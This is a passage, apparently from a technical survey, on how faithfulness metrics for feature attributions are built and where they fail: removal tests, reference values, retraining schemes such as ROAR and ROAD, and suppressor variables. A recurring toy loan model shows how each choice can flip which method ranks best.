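### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Explanations of text often take the form of a rationale made up of highlighted words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, scored a rationale R by two differences:

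comprehensiveness = s(x) − v(N∖R)

sufficiency = s(x) − v(R)

The score s is the probability of the predicted class, and removal means deleting the words. Higher comprehensiveness is better because deleting the rationale should lower s. Lower sufficiency is better, despite the name, because it measures how much s falls when the model is given only the rationale.

To test an attribution this way, an evaluator must first turn it into a rationale by taking its top k words. DeYoung and colleagues suggest setting k to the average length of the rationales that people marked in the same dataset, or averaging the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. Neither measure depends on the order of words within the rationale or on the attribution's scores for words outside it.

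On the loan model, changing k from one to two reverses the ranking of A and B on both measures. Comprehensiveness is the score drop from the earlier comparison, which favoured A with one feature and B with two. The sufficiency gap with one feature is 1.0 for A and 0.4 for B. With two features, B's gap is still 0.4, but A's falls to 0 because its top two features, the job and one guarantor, are enough for the full score.

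A sufficiency gap can be negative. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, LIME's gap was −0.154, so the model was more confident after seeing only LIME's top words than after seeing the whole passage. Since lower is better, a rationale that leaves out the evidence against the prediction can score better than one that gives exactly the same confidence as the whole passage.

*ERASER* also reports a reversal like the one between A and B. On five of its seven datasets, gradients beat attention weights (the weights a network assigns to each word as it reads) on comprehensiveness but did worse on sufficiency, though only by 0.015 at most. On three of those five, gradients also did slightly worse on sufficiency than a random ordering of words. DeYoung and colleagues included the random ordering because the scores depend heavily on the model and the texts. It left a sufficiency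 gap of 0.330 for film reviews and 0.487 for e-SNLI, a dataset of short sentence pairs. A gap of 0.4 would therefore be worse than chance for film reviews but better than chance for e-SNLI.

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar pair of tests for tabular data, but adds random noise to features instead of removing them. PGI is the average absolute change in the predicted probability when noise is added to the top k features, and higher is better. PGU is the same quantity for the remaining features, and lower is better. Because the change is absolute, a rise counts as much as a fall, so neither test measures whether a feature supported the prediction.

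### Predicting the size of the change

In a magnitude test, the evaluator chooses which features to change, and the attribution has to predict the result. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, measure faithfulness as a correlation. The evaluator fixes a number of features m, draws random sets S of that size, and resets the features in each set to their reference values. The score is

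corr over sets S of (Σ over i in S of aᵢ, s(x) − v(N∖S))

which runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. Bhatt and colleagues caution that the estimate may be inaccurate, because an evaluator can try only a sample of the possible sets.

The correlation depends on the relative sizes of the attribution values but not on their scale, so doubling every value leaves it unchanged. Adding 10 to every value also leaves it unchanged, because all the sets have the same size. On the loan model, the correlation takes its most extreme possible values. It is 1 for A and −1 for B when m = 1, and the reverse when m = 2.

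Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replace the correlation with a squared error. Let I be a random vector of changes, so that the altered input is x − I. Then

infidelity = expected value over I of [Σ over i of Iᵢaᵢ − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

and lower is better. The changes can set features to their reference values, add noise to those values, or blot out squares of an image. Infidelity takes account of both the sign and the size of every attribution value, so an attribution on the wrong scale does badly even if its order is perfect.

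The formula multiplies each attribution by the size of the change in its feature, so the attributions must work like slopes. Some methods, such as gradient times input, produce attributions that are already multiplied by the feature's value. Yeh and colleagues adjust the formula for these methods and compare the two kinds separately. The distinction doesn't matter for the loan model, because every removal changes a feature by exactly 1.

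When features are removed one at a time, infidelity is the mean squared error from the earlier comparison, which is 0 for A and 0.17 for B. When they are removed in pairs, A's infidelity is 0.33, because A predicts no loss from removing both guarantors and the true loss is 1. B predicts that loss correctly, but it predicts a loss of 0.9 instead of 0.4 when either guarantor is removed along with the job, so its infidelity is again 0.17. Infidelity compares the drop in the model's score with the sum of the removed features' attributions, so no attribution can be exactly right for every set when features interact in this way.

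### Why redundant features reverse the order

Sorting the tests by how many features are missing from the altered input shows one pattern across all the results for the loan model.

| Test | Features missing | Better | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, top feature | 1 | Higher | 0.4 | 0 | A |
| Sufficiency, top two features | 1 | Lower | 0 | 0.4 | A |
| Faithfulness correlation, single features | 1 | Higher | 1 | −1 | A |
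| Infidelity, single features | 1 | Lower | 0 | 0.17 | A |
| Comprehensiveness, top two features | 2 | Higher | 0.4 | 1.0 | B |
| Sufficiency, top feature | 2 | Lower | 1.0 | 0.4 | B |
| Faithfulness correlation, pairs | 2 | Higher | −1 | 1 | B |
| Infidelity, pairs | 2 | Lower | 0.33 | 0.17 | B |
| Deletion area | 0 to 3 | Lower | 0.90 | 0.83 | B |
| Insertion area | 0 to 3 | Higher | 0.83 | 0.90 | B |

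A scores better than B in every test with one feature missing, but B scores better in every test with two missing. The ranking reverses because the guarantors are redundant, so they matter more than the job only when a test can remove both at once. If the guarantors contributed independently, occlusion and Shapley values would give the same attribution, and the ranking could not reverse.

The areas under the deletion and insertion curves depend on how much each step contributes, even though averaging over every number of missing features makes them look more neutral. A is ahead by 0.4 on either curve with one feature missing, and B is ahead by 0.6 with two missing, so B wins overall by a small margin.

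Real inputs are often redundant. Yeh and colleagues remove whole squares from a photograph rather than scattered pixels, because neighbouring pixels show nearly the same thing and deleting scattered ones loses very little information. An evaluator therefore has to choose how much to remove at once, and the user's question is the best guide. Removing one feature at a time suits the applicant who worries about losing one guarantor, while an auditor who wants to know what the approval depends on should remove features together.

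### Why ranking tests and magnitude tests disagree

Two attributions can rank features in the same order but give them very different numbers. With each feature kept half the time, RISE gives the loan model (1.2, 1.2, 1.15), the same order as B. It therefore has the same deletion and insertion areas, comprehensiveness, and sufficiency as B. But its infidelity is 1.15 for single features and 3.19 for pairs, while B's is 0.17 for both. RISE's numbers are average scores with a feature visible, and they aren't meant to predict how far the score falls when that feature is removed.

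The opposite can also happen, because a small change in the numbers can alter the order. If B's values shift to (0.45, 0.45, 0.46), the job moves into first place and the deletion area worsens from 0.83 to 0.90, the same as A's. The infidelity over pairs hardly changes, rising from 0.17 to 0.18. Ranking tests suit users who will look only at the top few features, and magnitude tests suit those who will use the numbers, so a method can be good for one group and poor for the other.

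### When the method and the test compute the same thing

A's perfect infidelity for single features is no surprise. The test checks the same score drops that occlusion records. Yeh and colleagues show that this is a general phenomenon. For any choice of random changes I, the attribution with the lowest possible infidelity is the ordinary least-squares fit,

a* = (E[I Iᵀ])⁻¹ · E[I · (s(x) − s(x − I))]

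provided the inverse exists. If I makes a tiny change to one feature at a time, the best attribution is the gradient. If I removes one feature at a time, occlusion is best, once the formula allows for the multiplication by the input. If I removes random sets with a particular weighting, the Shapley values are best.

The weighting for Shapley values gives infinite weight to removing every feature at once, which forces the attribution to add up to the whole change in the score. On the loan model, the sets of one and two features all have equal weight, and over these six sets A and B tie with an infidelity of 0.17. Only removing all three features breaks the tie, because the score then falls by 1.4, as B predicts, while A predicts 0.4. Without the requirement to match the whole change, the best attribution would be (0.3, 0.3, 0.2), with an infidelity of 0.07. None of the standard methods produces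 those numbers for this model, but anyone who knows the test can calculate them.

Yeh and colleagues saw the same advantage. They designed an attribution method to minimise infidelity when random squares of an image are removed, then scored it on that test. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, its infidelity was 2.27, compared with 5.78 for KernelSHAP and about 16 for gradients and integrated gradients. They call this result expected because the method optimises the measure. When they switched to the changes that define Shapley values, SHAP had the lowest infidelity.

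Ranking tests can give a similar advantage. On *ERASER*, LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency on six of the seven datasets. LIME fits its linear model to texts with random words deleted, so it learns from inputs much like those in the test. It still had to estimate the effects of deleting words from a limited sample, and the results are evidence that it did so well, but weaker evidence that it would win on other kinds of changes. RISE has a comparable advantage on insertion, because it averages the model's score over partly visible images. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, its insertion scores on four networks ranged from 0.44 to 0.55. Occlusion, which learns only from images with a small part missing, scored between 0.12 and 0.15, and did worse than a random control on three of the networks.

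The clearest example on real data comes from *OpenXAI*, which compared explanations of a logistic regression model trained on home-equity credit records. In such a model, adding noise to a feature changes the prediction roughly in proportion to the feature's weight, so ranking features by weight should give nearly the highest PGI possible. Gradients rank features this way and had a PGI of 0.076, compared with 0.045 for SHAP and 0.039 for random attributions. SHAP scored low because the test rewards ranking by weight, whereas SHAP's values are contributions, which also depend on how far each feature is from its reference value.

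Samek and colleagues considered whether their test favoured LRP and concluded that it did not. The test assumes only that a good heat map ranks regions by relevance, and does not use LRP's rule that relevance must add up to the score. This answers the most direct form of the objection. However, the test replaced whole squares with random values, whereas saliency measures the effect of small changes to pixels, which they acknowledge is a slightly different problem.

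These tests remain in use. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compares LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, another name for occlusion, on 32 datasets. Its measures include pixel flipping, applied to table columns instead of pixels, and the faithfulness estimate, which correlates the attribution values with the changes in the prediction when features are altered. If an evaluator alters one feature at a time and uses the same reference values as the ablation, feature ablation will get a perfect correlation on any model whose features have unequal effects. This includes models like the one in the loan example, where feature ablation gives both guarantors zero.

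## What should replace a removed feature, and can that choice decide the winner?

Removing a feature usually means replacing it, because a neural network takes a fixed number of pixels or columns. Every test on the loan model so far has used zero as the reference value. With 0.5 instead, A beats B on both deletion (where lower is better) and insertion (where higher is better).

| Reference value | Deletion, A | Deletion, B | Insertion, A | Insertion, B | Winner |
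|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.90 | B |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 1.37 | 1.37 | 1.23 | A |

A guarantor with a value of 0.5 covers half of what the lender wants, so two of them together still satisfy the lender. The evaluator can therefore lower the score only by changing the job, the feature A ranks first.

The winner changes when the reference passes 1/6. B's numbers are Shapley values calculated with a reference of 0. For a reference r between 0 and 0.5, the Shapley values are 0.5 − r for each guarantor and 0.4(1 − r) for the job, so the job also moves into first place at r = 1/6. At r = 0.5 they are (0, 0, 0.2), so the job is the top feature, as it is in A. Shapley values therefore do well on either test if they use that test's reference. B lost the second test because it compares the applicant with someone who has no guarantors, while the test uses someone who has two half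 guarantors.

An evaluator can avoid this mismatch by giving every method the reference that the test uses, except saliency, which doesn't use one. The user's question may also call for a particular reference. For the credit denial notices, an applicant who only just qualified was the better choice.

### Lost information or a strange input?

The loan model is a formula that is equally meaningful for every input. A trained network poses a further problem, because a photograph with a grey square in it is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. If the score falls, the square may have covered evidence the model relied on, or the square itself may have disturbed the model.

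*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how much replacing pixels can disturb an image classifier. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify the images, but the original network couldn't use it.

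Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this way of stating the problem is incomplete. They argue that for one trained model, the cause of a fall in score is always clear, because the evaluator changed the features. They worry about what determines the model's response to that change. In their example, a classifier is trained to judge the sentiment of single words, and an evaluator removes a word by substituting a special mask token. Every importance score then depends on the model's output for that token. The token never appears in the sentiment data, so the output depends largely on the model's starting weights and training settings. The explanation therefore mostly reflects these factors, although people expect it to reflect what the model learned from data.

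An applicant wants to know how the model treats ordinary applications. The model's response to a strange input in a removal test may be poor evidence about that, even though arbitrary behaviour is still the model's behaviour.

### Eleven replacements on the same photographs

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) applied over 15 attribution methods to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and repeated the deletion and insertion tests with 11 kinds of replacement. Five were plain colours, including zero and the dataset's average colour. Two were random noise, two shuffled the image's own pixels, and two scrambled its frequencies. The methods' deletion ranking changed so much across replacements that the researchers warn someone could choose a replacement to favour a particular method.

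The choice of replacement can change which removal order scores best even for a linear model, s(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b. Setting feature i to zero lowers the score by wᵢxᵢ, and the deletion area is smallest when the features with the largest drops go first. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all produce that order, so all four are optimal. If the evaluator instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature, the score changes by wᵢ/2 on average, whatever the feature's value, so the best order depends on the weights alone. With weights of 3 and 1 and values of 1 and 4, zeroing lowers the score by 3 for the first feature and 4 for the second, but noise changes the score three times as much on average when added to the first.

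Picard and colleagues conclude that noise makes saliency and SmoothGrad optimal, since both return the weights of a linear model. This result appears to have the wrong sign. Adding a positive amount to a feature with a positive weight raises the score, so reversing saliency's order gives the smallest deletion area. The choice of replacement can still decide the winner, because one test favours an order by wᵢxᵢ and the other an order by wᵢ. The experiments on photographs also replaced pixels with noise instead of adding noise to them. For a linear model, this lowers the score by wᵢ(xᵢ − 0.5) on average, which can give yet another order.

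Picard and colleagues argue that insertion is a less safe test than deletion, even though its ranking hardly changed between replacements on the ResNet-50. They measured how unusual each altered image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from highly out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images close to normal ones. Insertion starts from an image made up entirely of the replacement, so attributions score well mainly by quickly making the image look normal again, and a stable ranking on that task isn't evidence of faithfulness. The ranking was also less stable on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

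### Can a better replacement solve the problem?

Picard and colleagues want a replacement that removes information and keeps the image in distribution. None of the 11 replacements they tested did both. The ones that lowered the network's logits most also moved the images furthest from the training data. The network also confidently predicted some class for most images that contained only a replacement, so the replacements were not blank inputs to it.

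They therefore generate a separate replacement for each model, by searching for an image that brings the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer to zero:

φ* = arg min over φ of ‖f(F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ)))‖²

Here f is the network up to that layer and F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which builds an image from its frequencies. The search adjusts only the phases φ and keeps the strength of each frequency, r, fixed at the dataset's average so that the image resembles natural ones. If the layer's outputs are all zero, the final logits depend only on the last layer's bias terms. Picard and colleagues generated such images for nine networks, and the images differed greatly between networks.

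The generated images gave a better trade-off than the standard replacements, but this doesn't show that using them ranks methods correctly. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search may miss the best image. The search also brings the layer to zero only for the whole image, so a patch of that image in the middle of a photograph could still affect the network.

Another option is to have a generative model fill the gap with realistic content. *IBO* (2024) does this for microscope images of tissue with a diffusion model, the kind of system behind many image generators. Picard and colleagues object with the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. Whether the evaluator removes the snow or the dog, the generator uses the rest of the picture to fill the gap with snow. They also show that a generator can reconstruct images with the same content from two very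 different masks, one scattered at random and one structured, so both masks would get the same deletion score.

An explanation of the husky classifier should identify the snow even when every patch of it can be predicted from the others. A defender of generative filling could argue that snow the generator can restore from its surroundings is redundant, so removing it should not affect the classifier's score. But then the test measures how well the rest of the photograph predicts the missing part.

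### Retraining the model after removal

Hooker and colleagues took a different approach, which was to make the altered images normal by training on them. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
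4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and repeat the training five times.

Lower accuracy after removing the top-ranked features indicates a better attribution. Hooker and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until they began removing the informative features.

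They then ran ROAR on three large photograph datasets. Saliency, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation, another gradient method, all did worse than a random ordering of the pixels at every level of removal. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients over those copies.

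The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a retrained model, not the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues accept this but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original model as well. It is less safe to conclude from unchanged accuracy that the removed features were uninformative. Suppose a lender's model relies only on the first guarantor, and the second guarantor always has the same value as the first. After the evaluator removes the first, a retrained model can use the second and be just as accurate, so ROAR would give a poor score to a perfectly faithful attribution. Hooker and colleagues recommend testing several levels of removal, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last redundant feature goes. That can reveal redundancy in the data, but not which of two identical features the original model used.

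ROAR also produces one result for a whole dataset, as Hase and colleagues point out, so it can't show whether the explanation of a particular prediction is faithful.

### How the shape of the mask gives away the answer

Retraining can give a good attribution a bad score. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) describes a classifier that predicts whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good attribution highlights the object, so the evaluator blanks it out. A retrained network can then predict the correct side from the position of the blank area. Accuracy stays high, which counts against the attribution.

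They express this using mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let x′ be the altered image, c the correct class, and m the mask, meaning the pattern of removed pixels. Then

I(x′; c) = I(x′; c | m) + I(c; m) − I(c; m | x′)

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right, which the test should measure, is the information the remaining pixels give about the class once the mask is known. The second is the information the mask alone gives about the class. The third would offset the second, but it is zero whenever the network can work out the mask from the altered image, as it can when every removed pixel has the same colour.

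Rong and colleagues tested how much the masks revealed about the class by training a network only on masks from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. With masks from one explanation method, the network identified the class almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

ROAD (remove and debias) makes it hard to detect which pixels were removed. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If some neighbours are also missing, it solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't detect the averaging.

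When a fixed colour replaced the removed pixels, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated rankings of eight methods, with a rank correlation of −0.01 after retraining. ROAD's filling raised this to 0.61. With ROAD's filling, retraining also made little difference to the rankings. Those with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 for one removal order and 0.94 for the other. Rong and colleagues therefore leave retraining out, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. ROAD therefore tests the original model, which answers the main objection to ROAR.

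Agreement between the two orders is encouraging but doesn't prove that either is right. On the loan model, no order of features is best for both deletion and insertion, and Rong and colleagues say that perfect agreement may be undesirable. Averaging neighbours also leaves behind some of the information it is supposed to remove. As *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes, this way of filling in features works only for images, since neighbouring columns in a loan application need not be similar.

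### Blurring an attribution improves its score

Another weakness of ROAR and ROAD is that their scores can improve even when the attributions gain no information about the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, updated for a 2026 workshop), Song, Cha and Seo blurred finished attributions without using the model or the image. This improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81.

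This alone doesn't show that the tests are flawed. Blurring may improve a noisy heat map without adding information, just as averaging several noisy thermometer readings can give a better estimate. A second experiment is harder to dismiss. Song and colleagues compared two control explanations that contain no information about any model. One removes randomly scattered pixels, and the other removes a single random rectangle. On a dataset of bird photographs with half of each image removed, ROAR accuracy was 71% for the scattered pixels and 28% for the rectangle, which makes the rectangle a much better explanation by ROAR's standard.

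The likely reason is that nearby pixels resemble each other, so removing scattered pixels leaves most of a bird recognisable, while removing a large rectangle can hide it. This may explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects. Song and colleagues found that the smoothness of the masks accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy across attribution methods, depending on the dataset and the amount removed. They recommend reporting smoothness alongside the score.

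They also give an example in which the best-scoring explanation contains no information about the model. The correct label always equals x₁, and x₂ is irrelevant. If a badly trained model relies on x₂, a faithful attribution ranks x₂ first, but it scores poorly because a model retrained without x₂ can still predict the label from x₁. An "attribution" that ranks x₁ first for every model gets a perfect ROAR score.

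### Training the model on masked inputs

If a model wasn't trained on inputs with missing features, its developer can add some to the training data. Hase and colleagues did this for text classifiers by adding a copy of each training text with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words, chosen at random. Because the choice doesn't depend on any explanation, the pattern of missing words can't reveal the class. Accuracy on normal texts fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by as much as 22.9 points.

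They also compared five ways of removing words. For models with ordinary training, the best were replacing the word with the mask token and making the network ignore it. Averaging over plausible substitutes from a language model was often more than 10 points worse. This is further evidence against realistic filling, although some substitutes may have changed the meaning of the text. The choice hardly mattered after masked training.

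Training on masked texts changed which explanation methods scored best. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, Anchors had a lower, and so better, sufficiency gap than LIME for ordinary models (11.9 points against 20.0). For models trained on masked texts, LIME did better (27.1 against 31.0). Most methods also scored worse on these models. Hase and colleagues think this is because strange inputs make it easier to find a few words whose removal pushes the model's confidence to an extreme. They consider the worse scores more trustworthy, and warn against preferring ordinary models because they seem easier to explain.

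This remedy tests the model being explained only if the developer adopts masked training before deployment, so an outside auditor can't apply it to a lender's existing model.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, instead make a copy of the finished model and train the copy a little further on randomly masked inputs. Their test also limits how much it removes. If the explanation consists of the top s of n features, and the extra training removed at most a fraction β of the input, the test removes a random share α of those s features, where

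α = min(α₀, βn/s)

and α₀ is the share the evaluator would otherwise use. The number of missing features therefore never exceeds βn, the most that the copy met in training.

Zheng and colleagues checked the test by taking attributions from an established method and replacing growing portions with noise. More noise should lower the score, so they knew the correct order in advance. The table shows how well each test recovered that order when removing the most important pixels, where 1 is the correct order and −1 is the reverse. Partial removal means removing a random share of the top features without extra training.

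| Attribution and dataset | Plain removal | ROAR | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR almost always gave the noisiest explanations the best scores. F-Fidelity did best overall, but partial removal matched it in three of the four rows, so removing less at once accounts for much of the improvement. The extra training helped only in the hardest case, where the ranking was still imperfect.

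Telling a good attribution from a noisy version of itself is also easier than ranking two reasonable methods. The scores come from a retrained copy, so they may not reflect the original model. Hase and colleagues raise this objection to using a separate model for evaluation. A light adjustment probably changes a model less than ROAR's training from scratch, but an evaluator would have to check that.

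### Combining both removal orders

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, keep the original model and try to cancel the effect of the replacement. Their measure, symmetric relevance gain (SRG), is

SRG = area when the least important features go first − area when the most important go first

A higher SRG is better. If both runs use the same reference value, the first area equals the insertion area, because its curve and the insertion curve pass through the same images in opposite directions, so SRG equals the insertion area minus the deletion area. A random ranking scores zero on average, since its reverse is also random. Any damage the replacement does equally in both runs cancels out.

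Blücher and colleagues report that SRG ranks methods consistently across 40 ways of replacing pixels. Picard and colleagues instead found SRG as unstable as deletion and insertion when they calculated it for 12 methods and 10 replacements, using 14,000 explanations of a ResNet-50. They attribute the difference to the 40 replacements being mild, which leaves much of the information in place. Both results can be correct if SRG is reliable among mild replacements but unreliable once stronger ones are included.

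The loan model shows why subtraction can't always help. With a reference of 0, SRG is −0.07 for A and 0.07 for B. With a reference of 0.5, it is 0.13 for A and −0.13 for B. The winner changes from B to A because the lender accepts two half guarantors but not two absent ones. The formula has no out-of-distribution behaviour for subtraction to cancel.

Papers now commonly report faithfulness as a difference between insertion and deletion. *Learn to Rank* (2026) uses such a difference as an overall score for image explanations. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a network to produce attributions with the best possible area. To compute faithfulness, they follow Petsiuk and colleagues, using zeros for deletion and a blurred image for insertion. Subtracting two areas measured that way loses much of SRG's protection, because the two curves no longer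 pass through the same images and the side effects of zeros and blurring need not cancel.

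## Can methods be compared on problems where the right explanation is known?

Removal tests score an explanation by how the model responds to altered inputs, and the way the inputs are altered can determine which method scores best. A known-answer test is more direct because the evaluator builds the data or the model so that the correct explanation is known in advance, then compares each method's attributions with it.

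The right explanation can be defined as the features that are statistically related to the label or as the features that the model uses. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the two and tests methods against the features the model uses, even if the model relies on a spurious correlation. Many other benchmarks use the first definition and assume that a well-trained model uses all the features related to the label and no others, but this assumption can fail even for a model that predicts perfectly.

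### A useful feature that says nothing about the label

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give an example with two features. The label z is either 1 or −1. The first feature is the label plus noise, x₁ = z + η, and the second is the same noise, x₂ = η. The best model computes

s(x) = x₁ − x₂ = z

and is always right. A model that sees only x₂ can do no better than chance, while a model that sees only x₁ goes wrong whenever the noise outweighs the signal. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, because it helps by cancelling noise in another feature.

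Suppressors also occur outside toy examples. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model may subtract an age-dependent baseline from the measured value, which makes age a suppressor.

Most attribution methods give x₂ a nonzero score. Suppose z = 1 and η = 2, so the input is (3, 2). The gradient is (1, −1). With a reference of zero, occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values all return (3, −2). Wilming and colleagues derive similar results for LIME and several other methods when the noise in the two features is only partly correlated.

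Removal tests favor explanations that give x₂ this credit. The full model's mean squared error is 0. If the noise has variance σ², setting x₂ to zero raises the error to σ², and setting x₁ to zero raises it to 1 + σ². When the noise variance is large, x₂ therefore looks almost as important as x₁.

### Is it a mistake to credit the suppressor?

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically related to the label. Under that rule any credit to x₂ is an error, which *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) calls a false positive. Haufe and colleagues defend the rule by pointing to how people use explanations. A doctor who knows that age has no bearing on the disease may reject a sound model because the explanation highlights age. An auditor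 who sees that an explanation credits a protected attribute, such as sex, can't tell whether a hiring model exploits the attribute or removes its influence from other features. *Feature salience* (2026), which tests methods on images with watermarks, also concludes that faithfulness tests are unsuitable for detecting shortcuts because they give higher scores to explanations that credit suppressors.

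Haufe and colleagues also question whether the model "uses" x₂ at all. The model's output is z, which is independent of the noise. If the noise changed, x₁ and x₂ would change together and the output would stay the same. But changing x₂ alone does change the output. The dispute is largely about which of these changes an explanation should describe.

Methods that satisfy the rule also have problems. Pattern, which Haufe and colleagues favour, scores each feature of a linear model by its covariance with the model's output. This score is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, as they want. But a feature that the model ignores also gets a nonzero score if it correlates with the output.

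The rule also fails for some interactions. Suppose a label is positive when exactly one of two switches is on, and each switch is on half the time. Knowing the state of only one switch doesn't help predict the label, so the rule would count credit to either switch as a mistake, even though a model needs both. *cc-Shapley* (2026) uses an interaction of this kind to show that judging features one at a time isn't enough.

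In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare two versions of Shapley values and think the right choice between them depends on the application. The interventional version fills in missing features without regard to the known ones, while the conditional version uses only values that are plausible given the known ones. In their examples, one version works better for credit risk and the other for biological discovery. Researchers still disagree about which to use. Sarpong and Commey describe one group that recommends the interventional version for nearly everything, because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Another group prefers the conditional version for managing risk, because the interventional one queries the model on feature combinations that never occur.

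Conditional Shapley values still give x₂ some credit, because knowing x₂ along with x₁ makes the prediction certain. If the noise is Gaussian with variance 4, the expected label given x₁ alone is tanh(x₁/4), which is 0.64 at the input (3, 2). The conditional Shapley values are then 0.82 for x₁ and 0.18 for x₂.

If faithfulness means accuracy about the model's behaviour, crediting x₂ is correct, because changing x₂ alone changes the score. The credit misleads readers who take it as evidence that x₂ is related to the label, and Haufe and colleagues are probably right that many do. A benchmark that counts only informative features as correct will therefore penalise faithful methods whenever its data contain suppressors.

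### Synthetic data with a trained model

The most common approach is to generate artificial data and train an ordinary model on it. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) presents XAI-Bench, which draws the features from a known distribution, such as a Gaussian in which every pair of features has the same correlation ρ. It can then calculate the exact distribution of the missing features given the known ones, which is normally impossible with real data. This gives the trained model's true conditional Shapley values, and XAI-Bench scores each method by its correlation with them. It also runs several removal tests.

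The table shows some results for a neural network with ρ = 0.5. SHAPR is a version of SHAP for correlated features, MAPLE is a local linear method, and breakDown picks features greedily by their effect on the output. Single-feature correlation compares attributions with the change in score when one feature is missing. Monotonicity checks whether the effects come in the right order as the evaluator adds features one by one.

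| Measure | Better | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME | MAPLE | breakDown | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true Shapley values | Higher | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.53 | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Single-feature correlation | Higher | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Infidelity | Lower | 0.050 | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.019 | 0.126 | 0.114 |
| Monotonicity | Higher | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

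Three methods each come first on at least one measure. SHAPR's lead in the top row is expected, because it estimates the same conditional Shapley values that are used as the correct answer. breakDown does worst on that row and best on monotonicity, but all the methods perform only slightly differently from random scores on monotonicity.

Liu and colleagues also found that single-feature correlation tends to fall as the features become more correlated, by as much as 90% for LIME when ρ reaches 0.99. Some of this drop may come from the measure, which replaces a missing feature with values predicted from the others. When features are nearly identical, removing one changes very little, and that change depends on small differences between them.

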